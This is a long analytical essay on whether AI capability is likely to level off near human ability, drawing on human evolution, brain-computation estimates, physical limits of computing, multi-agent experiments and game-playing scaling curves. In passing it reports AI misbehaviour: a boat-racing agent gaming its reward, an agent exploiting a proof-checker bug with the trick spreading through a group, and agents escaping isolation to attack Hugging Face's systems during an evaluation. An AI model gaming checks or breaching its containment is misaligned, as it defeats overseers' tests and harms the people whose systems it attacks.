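Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, dispute the idea that the mother's pelvis limits how far a baby's brain can grow before birth. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than they would expect for a primate of our size, so it doesn't look cut short. A newborn human's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, against about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee. For a human baby to reach the chimpanzee's stage before birth, the mother's pelvis would have to be about three centimetres wider, which is within the range of women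 today. In tests on 15 men and women, hip width did not predict how hard the hip muscles had to work in walking and running. Dunsworth and colleagues think the mother's metabolism sets the limit, and that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply.

Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) have since defended the dilemma in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. They re-examined data on 23 women and found that the energy used by the hip muscles does rise with hip width, though weakly. Haeusler and colleagues had already found a similar weak effect when they re-examined another study's data. Grunstra and colleagues add that a wider birth canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders such as prolapse, which would have favoured narrower hips even if walking had not. *Take it to the limit* (2023) questions the metabolic explanation, and treats the choice between it and the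 obstetrical dilemma as unsettled. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) argues that neither limit mattered much until brains had already grown.

Whether the birth canal or the mother's energy supply limited human brain size makes little difference to the plateau question, because machines face neither limit. The birth canal is a weaker argument than it first seems, because it limits the size of newborns' heads, not adults', and more than two-thirds of the brain's growth comes after birth. The energy needed to feed that growth for years is better documented, and I would use it in the model if I had to choose a single c.

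### Whether the balance had settled

Human ability may still have been rising when our ancestors began to farm, whereas the cost-benefit argument assumes it had levelled off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. If ability rises slowly, the first species capable of building a civilisation will do so before it has had time to evolve much beyond the minimum ability required.

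Genetic change is slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one carrier in 10,000 to half the population. Farming began only about 400 generations ago. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 200,000 years by then. If individual intelligence had been the only thing missing, it would be odd that people took so long to start farming and then did so independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. A milder climate, denser populations and accumulated knowledge may have mattered more. Even if Bostrom is right, his claim is about the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires, and the maximum possible could still be only slightly higher.

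Ancient DNA can help show whether selection on the mind had stopped. Researchers find thousands of genetic variants associated with slightly higher test scores or longer schooling in people alive today. They add up these small effects to score each ancient genome, then check whether the scores rise or fall over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. It found changes of about one standard deviation over the last 10,000 years in the scores for several traits, including a rise in those that predict cognitive performance.

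*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026) also reports that a score for general cognition rose across 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, though a separate score for variants linked to language stayed flat. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* (2025) found no overall selection over the past 15,000 years for or against variants linked to dyslexia.

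These results are open to dispute. Akbari and colleagues caution that the variants' effects were measured in industrialised societies, so nobody knows what the same variants did for a Bronze Age herder. In their test of single variants, those tied to blood, immunity and inflammation appeared among the strongly selected ones at three to eight times the expected rate, but those tied to mental and nervous traits appeared no more often than chance. The rise in the cognitive score therefore comes from many tiny shifts in variant frequency, and migration can produce similar shifts. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024), for example, attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry from the Eurasian steppe rather than to selection. Akbari and colleagues designed their method to correct for such mixing, but small errors could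 add up over thousands of variants.

The size of the change is also easy to overstate. If a score correlates at 0.3 with test results, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score predicts a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the results, or less than five IQ points. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), takes the study to confirm that human evolution accelerated in recent millennia. That makes it harder to treat the human body as a set of trade-offs that evolution had finished settling, but it is only modest evidence that intelligence in particular was still rising.

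### The case that people are near the top

Anyone who thinks human ability is close to a limit can accept most of this biology and draw the opposite conclusion. Intelligence gave our species control of nearly every habitat on land, so its benefit must have been very large. If more of it was possible without excessive biological drawbacks, natural selection should have produced it. Similarly, Bostrom and Sandberg ask anyone who proposes to enhance human beings why we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this question the "evolutionary optimality challenge".

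The brain also looks like an efficient design. It uses 25 watts to do everything a person can do, and the near-constant energy use per neuron in rodents and primates suggests that evolution had little inefficiency left to remove. Primates seem to have escaped a limit that constrains rodents. Herculano-Houzel explains that neurons get larger and more thinly spread as rodent brains grow, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size. A mouse brain scaled up by the rodent rule to 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 30 kilograms, compared with 1.5 kilograms for a human brain.

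Some trade-offs come from the nature of thinking rather than from the body, and these are a more serious problem for the view that machines will go much higher. Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria described in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), had a memory with no obvious limit but complained that he could not remember faces, because he noticed every change of expression. Forgetting detail may be part of how people generalise. Attention involves a similar trade-off. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that the stimulant modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones. Someone who already concentrates well may gain nothing from concentrating harder, and may fail to notice when to try something else.

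A machine has to decide when to give up on an idea as well. Suppose that working on one idea for time t yields F(t), with less and less to gain as time passes, and that switching to another takes time T. The average yield is F(t)/(t + T), which is highest when

F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T)

A thinker should switch ideas as soon as the current one yields less per minute than the average. With F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and a switching time of five seconds, the best moment to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Persisting longer than that makes any thinker, biological or artificial, do worse.

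This trade-off determines the best balance, but it doesn't limit how good the result can be. If a thinker works and switches ten times as fast, the best moment to switch comes after 0.29 seconds and the average yield is ten times higher. The same applies to memory, since a computer can keep a complete record in one place and a summary in another. A trade-off prevents a mind from having more of everything only if its resources stay the same.

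A disputed genetic argument for steep diminishing returns concerns Gaucher's disease and related disorders, which are unusually common among Ashkenazi Jews. Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed in 2006 that one copy of a gene responsible for these disorders raises intelligence, so natural selection kept such genes even though two copies cause disease. Bostrom and Sandberg call the evidence indirect. Descent from a small founding population can also make harmful genes common without any such benefit. Even if the proposal were correct, it would show that quick genetic changes have side effects, not that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level.

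Bostrom and Sandberg give several answers to their own challenge, and some carry over to machines. Conditions have changed; food, for instance, is no longer scarce. We also want things that selection never rewarded. And evolution could not use certain materials or make certain leaps. It was unlikely to produce fast silicon chips, however useful, because living cells cannot build them. It also gets stuck when every small step makes matters worse, even if a large one would help. In their example, people might be better off without an appendix, but selection cannot shrink it away because a smaller one is more prone to infection.

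They add that if evolution could have reached the same result by another route, one still has to explain why it didn't. Evolution couldn't build with silicon, which explains why brains are slow but not why human brains lack more neurons or better wiring. To explain that, anyone who argues for a high plateau has to rely on energy, childhood and lack of time, for which the evidence is good but incomplete.

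Genetic differences among people are another reason to doubt that human intelligence is at the ceiling. Thousands of genetic variants influence test scores, and nobody carries the favourable version of all of them. If there were 1,000 variants with equal effects, and people had an even chance of inheriting the better version of each, the average person would have 500 better versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. Someone with all 1,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations above average. The effects would surely stop adding up long before that, and some of the variants must have hidden drawbacks. Still, the most intelligent people in history may not have been close to the limit of what human biology allows.

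### Whether AI training aims at intelligence

The other half of the argument is that engineers optimise AI systems for intelligence directly. They do not, because nobody knows how to score intelligence as such. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text. Engineers adjust the model to reduce

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text xᵢ after seeing the pieces before it. This measure treats all correct predictions alike. Raising the probability of the right word from one half to one improves the total by the same amount whether the word is "the" or the key step in a proof. (The text is also mostly human work, which raises separate questions about how far a model can go beyond it.)

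Later training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly. These rewards are closer to what users want, but a system can sometimes earn them without having the intended ability. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The agent outscored human players without finishing the race by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets.

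So evolution and training both work through proxies, but training's proxy clearly tracks intellectual ability more closely. Selection acted on the whole animal, and the immune results of Akbari and colleagues suggest that much of recent selection had nothing to do with thought. Bostrom and Sandberg add that selection can put only a few bits of information into the genome in each generation. Training repeatedly changes billions of numbers in a model, always to improve its performance on the task.

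The comparison is somewhat unfair to brains, though, because a genome specifies a brain that then learns for decades. Training a model corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood learning, while the engineers who choose its architecture and learning method do much of what evolution did for us. Those engineers test many designs and keep the ones that score well, so their search, too, is limited by the quality of their tests.

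A more defensible premise is that AI training is more direct than evolution for abilities that are easy to measure. This favours a high plateau in mathematics and programming, where evolution did little and a computer can check the answer. It gives less reason to expect one in judging whom to trust or planning over several years. Our ancestors faced those problems throughout their lives, and selection acted on the results over a very long time. A training run has few ways of rewarding a decision whose consequences take ten years to appear. If AI capability levels off near human ability anywhere, it is more likely to do so in these areas than in mathematics.

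### What one evolved example can show

Only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation, so we cannot compare a range of such species to see how intelligent they usually become. Any species that asks why its intelligence stopped where it did must have got at least as far as building such a civilisation.

Human evolution is a single case, but it still gives some information. Suppose the ultimate ceiling is either just above human ability or far above it. If it is just above, ability had to stop rising at about its present level, but if it is far above, ability would have stopped there only if something else, such as the energy a brain needs, got in the way. If the chance of that is p, the observed stop favours the near ceiling by a factor of 1/p.

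If someone starts by giving the near ceiling a 20 per cent chance, and thinks bodily constraints would very likely have stopped us even without a ceiling (p = 0.8), they should raise that chance to about 24 per cent. If they put p at 0.1, they should raise it to about 71 per cent. The better metabolism and childbirth explain where human evolution stopped, the less need there is for a ceiling to explain it. The evidence on energy makes a value as low as 0.1 hard to defend, but nobody can measure p, and people who disagree about it can reasonably disagree about the ceiling.

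The human brain sets a lower bound on what is possible, because 1.5 kilograms of matter and 25 watts are enough for everything people can do. It is much weaker evidence about where AI will first level off, which depends on the methods engineers have. They do not yet know how to build anything as efficient as a brain, and their present methods may reach their limit below human ability on some tasks and far above it on others.

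## How much room computers have above the brain

A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on 25 watts, while a company that wants more computing can build another data centre. To estimate how much difference this makes, some researchers compare brains and computers part by part, and others ask how far physics would let computers improve. They find that computers could far exceed the brain in speed, memory and the number of copies that can be made. It is much harder to say how much of that advantage would lead to better science or better judgement.

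### Computation and energy

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

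One way to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain is to count the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. A single leading AI chip can already do that many low-precision operations per second.

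The count may leave out complicated calculations in neurons' branches and the effects of slow chemical signals. Carlsmith considered the brain's other signalling processes and argued that they would not raise the total by much. Arithmetic may also be the wrong thing to count. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argued that the bottleneck is moving data in and out of memory. A model with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, so it would need a hundred consumer graphics cards however fast each one could multiply. A computer fast enough to match a brain would also need the right program, which nobody knows how to write.

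If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, and uses 25 watts, it performs 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is about four times the figure for current chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research group Forethought. But at the bottom of Carlsmith's range the brain is 25 times less efficient than a chip, and at the top it is 400 times more efficient.

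Computers make up for any such deficit with quantity. A data centre that uses one gigawatt, at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, performs 10²² FLOP per second. That equals ten million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate and 100,000 by his highest. Real workloads get less because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Genewein and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models grow.

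### Speed, memory and copying

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. According to *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication*, electronic pulses travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. That is more than a million times faster. In the millisecond or so that a nerve signal needs to cross a brain, an electronic pulse could travel 200 kilometres. But Végh and Berki (2022) point out in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* that signal travel time affects every kind of computing, technological or biological. In a chip that performs three billion steps a second, a pulse covers only about seven centimetres per step.

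People are also slow at taking in information and acting on it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist types ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers memorise the cube before they solve it. One of the world's best took about 5.5 seconds to memorise an arrangement that Zheng and Meister count as 65 bits, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros works out to about 5 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

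Zheng and Meister's data don't support a figure as round as 10 bits per second. Their own table gives 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the measure covers only high-level choices. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, it includes the decision about which face to turn but not the work of coordinating the fingers. Jiang considers it an open question whether plans or ideas move faster inside the brain than they come out.

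A bigger difficulty for the plateau question is that the rate measures only how quickly choices are made, not how good they are. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 legal moves conveys five bits, or less than 0.03 bits per second, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. A machine that reads and writes a million times faster than a person has a real advantage at summarising a library, but it wouldn't necessarily choose better chess moves.

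If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses can store about five bits, the brain can hold at most about 50 terabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome would add less than one. If they are right, people learn too slowly to come close to filling their memory in a lifetime. They concede that their calculation might miss some unconscious form of learning, but no one has proposed a convincing one. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and Genewein and colleagues think the amount such models can memorise is far from its technological limit.

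Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why the brain can do only one thing at a time. If people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, he said, the gap between their senses and their behaviour would be smaller. A company can get something like this by running 1,000 copies of a model. Each copy starts with everything the original has learned, whereas every new surgeon has to train for a decade or more. The copies can also pool their experience by averaging the changes that each one's learning would make to the model. The company can pause them, back them up and move them to better hardware.

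Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital systems. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have to build compact, abstract models of the world and of one another because they communicate so slowly. A machine without this limit might never need to, and so might be worse at abstraction. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

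### How far physics would let computers improve

Forethought estimates the total room for improvement in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method needs only a tenth of the computation to produce the same model, effective compute rises tenfold. Forethought gives separate estimates for software, chip technology and chip production, each in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The estimates ignore regulation, cost and other human constraints. Forethought calls the work "a rough research note" and says it is "less confident in its methods and conclusions" than usual.

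The software estimate starts with a person's lifetime learning, which the note puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. (Carlsmith's central figure gives about the same total over 30 years.) Extrapolating from earlier models, Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and their learning methods evolved through blind search. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's earlier estimate that fixing these problems would add another four to ten orders of magnitude. The total is nine to fifteen orders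 of magnitude, with a midpoint of twelve.

This is the least certain of the three estimates. If Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain is right, the first step adds seven orders of magnitude instead of five, and if his highest is right, it adds three. The further four to ten orders are based on a judgement about how badly people learn, not on a law of physics.

The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one discards at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude below the limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing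 information, could in principle exceed it. But for current types of chip, Forethought uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate that only a 200-fold improvement remains, a little over two orders of magnitude.

The production estimate is based on energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI uses 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips use roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by about 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add nine more.

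The estimates add up to about 23 orders of magnitude if computers run on energy captured on Earth, and 32 if they use the sun's whole output. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows roughly tenfold a year, as chips become 1.5 times more cost-effective, spending rises 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times more efficient. At that rate, 23 orders would take 23 years, but annual spending on chips would have to rise more than a billionfold. Economic limits will stop the trend long before physical limits do. The first plateau depends on the methods engineers have now, so the 200-fold estimate for present chip designs is a better guide to it than Landauer's limit.

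With that smaller number, hardware growth could end near brain parity. A 200-fold improvement would bring chips to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, its efficiency is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, and the best chips would be half as efficient. At his central estimate, they would be 50 times as efficient as the brain. Even chips with half the brain's efficiency could match its computation with 50 watts, which would cost half a cent an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. So hardware that stalled at parity could still support a vast number of brain-sized systems, if someone knew how to program them.

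### What more computing buys

Increasing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude does not necessarily make a system a trillion times as capable, because the gain depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in capability. If each further step in capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, the same growth in compute produces only steady progress. They do not know which will hold, and it could easily differ between tasks.

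For the exhaustive searches described earlier, the gain is small: twelve orders of magnitude add about 40 yes-or-no choices, and 23 add about 76. Text prediction also shows steeply diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's training loss L fell roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation spent on training. By this formula, each factor of ten reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and twelve factors of ten reduce it to a quarter. The formula must fail before then, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nor does anyone know what a quarter of the loss would mean for a surgeon or a diplomat. It might separate a passable assistant from a great scientist, or it might mostly consist of better guesses about word order.

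More computing also does little for a system limited by its design. Genewein and colleagues point out that successful AI systems rely on built-in assumptions to make learning and search manageable, and that these assumptions eventually limit what the systems can do. They observe that today's models level off fairly soon when given more computing time for a single question. If engineers find no better design, individual systems could level off near human ability even as data centres keep growing.

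### Large numbers of copies

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could go far beyond human organisations even if each system stalls at about the ability of a typical person, as long as effective compute keeps increasing. Companies could then run millions of these systems, each many times faster than a person, and the systems could divide a problem among themselves as firms and research fields do. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary. The company could also train one specialist and copy it a thousand times. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such an organisation would fall short of superintelligence, even though none of its members would be a genius.

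The estimate they cite for growth in the number of copies is about 25-fold a year. At that rate, one copy could become nearly ten million in five years. The uncertain part is how much these copies could accomplish together. A simple way to describe it is

output = s × Nᵖ

where N is the number of copies, s is the speed of each relative to a person, and p measures how well they work together. If p is 1, a million copies produce a million times as much as one. If p is 0.5, they produce 1,000 times as much, and if it is 0.2, only about 16 times.

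p falls below 1 because workers duplicate one another's efforts, wait for one another's results and spend time explaining what they have done. A million workers form about 500 billion pairs, so most pairs can never communicate directly, however fast the connections. Human organisations face the same losses, so the argument requires only that AI organisations handle them about as well. It would fail if AI organisations handled them much worse. For example, a group of 20,000 experts with p at 0.5 produces about 141 times as much as one expert. With p at 0.2, it would take about 57 billion AI copies of the same ability and speed as the experts to match that output.

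Speed helps much more than numbers when coordination is poor, because making workers faster doesn't add to the coordination they need. Making every copy ten times faster achieves as much as multiplying the number of copies by 100,000 if p is 0.2, or by 100 if p is 0.5. The strongest version of the collective argument therefore relies more on the copies' speed than on their number, though faster copies can't shorten an experiment that has to run in real time.

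### What groups of AI agents have done

Experiments so far confirm that the gain depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team across 180 set-ups, with the same tools and limits on computation. On a financial analysis task, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, so p in the formula was below zero. The teams were small, so the results may not hold for a million better-organised agents.

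A cruder approach is to let many copies attempt the same problem independently. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tried this on a set of real software faults, using automatic tests to check the repairs. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. If every attempt on every fault had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have fixed 82 per cent. The gain was smaller because some faults were easy for the model and it almost never fixed others. Where no automatic test existed, the usual ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

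These results support the objection that copies share blind spots. Suppose that N copies estimate some quantity, each with error variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, this falls toward a floor of ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, a million copies are no better than two independent judges, and if it is 0.1, they are about as good as ten. Genewein and colleagues accept that human groups owe much of their success to the diversity of their members, and leave open how far a group of near-identical models can match that success. Different instructions, different data or further training might make copies less alike, but it would also make sharing what they learn somewhat harder. Shared errors matter less in mathematics and programming, where a single copy with the right answer can prove it to the rest.

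Larger groups of agents can organise themselves, though not always to good effect. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

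Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Hundreds of agents can evidently work on a common project without anyone assigning them roles. But we can't estimate p from either case, because nobody measured how much one agent, or ten, would have achieved with the same time and computing power.

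### Whether anything lies above human understanding

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that machines could have a higher kind of intelligence than people. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so no computer is of a higher kind than the rest. Deutsch argues that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. He calls them "universal explainers" and holds that they can, in principle, understand anything that anyone can understand. In his view, an AI that could create explanations would be a person in the same sense. It might think faster and remember more, but people could make up those differences with computers and notes.

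Computer scientists have proved the equivalence for standard models of computing machines, but nobody has proved it for human understanding. Testing it would be hard, because people could not recognise a good explanation if they could not understand it. Being able to compute an answer may also not be enough to understand it. A patient person could carry out an AI's program with pencil and paper and get its answers, but might not know why they were correct.

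Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could account for most of what people mean by "far above human level". A computer can already search through vastly more options in an hour than a person can. People using computers would narrow that gap, but they would still read and decide at about 10 bits per second. An AI that thought like a person, but much faster and with a perfect memory, could outdo any research institute on problems that need no slow experiments. Deutsch's thesis implies that people could still understand anything such an AI discovered, given enough time and help.

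## What happened in games

In chess, draughts and Go, every position has a correct result under perfect play, even if nobody has worked it out. These games have a ceiling because no player can do better than perfect play. Their rating scales have no maximum, so a program's rating can keep rising after it has beaten every human opponent. Medicine and diplomacy have neither a known ceiling nor an open-ended scale, so games are the best place to see how far a machine can surpass people and what happens when it reaches the limit of the task.

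### Measuring playing strength

Chess organisers rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a 200-point gap gives the stronger player about 0.76. A 700-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)), or about 0.98. Over 100 games, the weaker player could expect about two points, the equivalent of four draws and no wins.

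The formula also means that every 400-point gain multiplies the odds, E/(1 − E), by ten. If a program gains a steady 50 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Elo measures only differences between players, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and ratings from groups that never play each other can't be compared. It also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings can't predict who will win there.

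### An experiment with a known ceiling

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports the cleanest experiment on a capability curve with a known ceiling. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so he could make the game harder just by enlarging the board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones set its rating to zero, so every other player's rating showed how far that player was from perfect play.

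He trained his players with AlphaZero, a method that Google DeepMind developed. A neural network looks at a position, estimates who will win and suggests promising moves. A search program uses those suggestions to look several moves ahead, which usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learns from the search's choices and from the results of the games, and the cycle repeats. It starts with random moves and sees no human games. (These results therefore do not show how good a chess model could become by learning only from weak players.)

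Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games against one another. When he plotted each network's strength against the computation used to train it, the result was a rough sigmoid that started at random play, rose and then flattened.

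He then took the best strength that any network had achieved with a given amount of computation. On a board b cells wide, with C floating-point operations of training, his fitted curve is approximately

Elo = 510 log₁₀C − 430b − 4,400

with a floor at random play and a ceiling at zero. A tenfold increase in computation is worth about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three. Setting the formula to zero gives the computation needed for perfect play, which rises sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider. By that rule, perfect play on the 9 × 9 board takes about 118,000 times as much computation as on the 3 × 3 board. Even so, Jones could train a perfect 9 × 9 player in under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

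Larger boards also leave more room for skill. On the fitted curve, the gap between random and perfect play grows from about 240 points on the smallest board to about 1,860 on the largest.

Jones found that a straight line that stops rising at the ceiling fitted the results as well as a smooth S-shaped curve did. On such a line, each tenfold increase in computation improves a player 300 points below perfect play as much as one 1,000 points below, so the rate of improvement doesn't show that the ceiling is near. Jones knew where the ceiling was because MoHex had already reached it, but people who fit curves to general AI progress have no such reference point.

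He tested no human players, so the experiment doesn't show where people would fall on the curve. But nothing in the method depends on human ability, and the best networks kept improving until the game left no room for improvement. A single network could level off sooner if it had too few neurons to learn more. The experiment therefore contains both kinds of plateau, one set by the method, which a larger network can get past, and one set by the task.

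Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found relationships similar to those for Hex in two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that a straight line in Elo is a power law if each player's strength is instead measured by a number γ, defined so that the first player's expected score is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, C, then means that γ grows roughly as C^1.25. The same results look like diminishing returns when measured in Elo and slightly increasing returns when measured in γ.

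Jones describes a toy game, suggested by the researcher Paul Christiano, that behaves almost the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. Perhaps a Hex player is in effect sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones acknowledges that the match might be a coincidence.

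### Draughts, chess and Go

English draughts, which Americans call checkers, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They first calculated the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. Then they searched forward from the opening until every line of play that could affect the game's result ended in a position whose result they knew. The project began in 1989 and took 18 years, including a pause of about five years while they waited for better computers.

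The best human player, Marion Tinsley, seems to have been close to this ceiling already. Schaeffer and colleagues count three losses between 1950 and 1991. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* gives seven losses over 45 years, out of tens of thousands of games. His results against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's group built, are stronger evidence than these counts, because human opponents may have missed his mistakes. Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, and they drew six games in 1994 before he withdrew because of illness.

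Suppose a perfect player would have beaten Tinsley once in 20 games and drawn the rest. Tinsley's expected score would have been 0.475, which corresponds to a gap of 17 Elo points. Nobody knows the true figure, but checkers ends in a draw whenever both sides play well, so a perfect player can't score much better than a very strong one. The gap between perfect play and other people was larger, since Schaeffer and colleagues judged that by 1996, after Tinsley's death, Chinook was much stronger than every living player.

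Chess left much more room above the best human play. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in May 2014, the highest rating any person has achieved, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by the research group AI Impacts. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, lists the program Lc0 at 3,610. If the two ratings are directly comparable, the 728-point gap gives Lc0 an expected score of 98.5 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

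More recent lists have higher numbers, but these are hard to compare with human ratings. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own tests, put Stockfish 19 at 3,905 in November 2026. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs at this level no longer have realistic human ratings. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives 4,101 for the leading program at Fischer Random, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. Each list has its own zero point, so subtracting Carlsen's rating from these figures would be a mistake.

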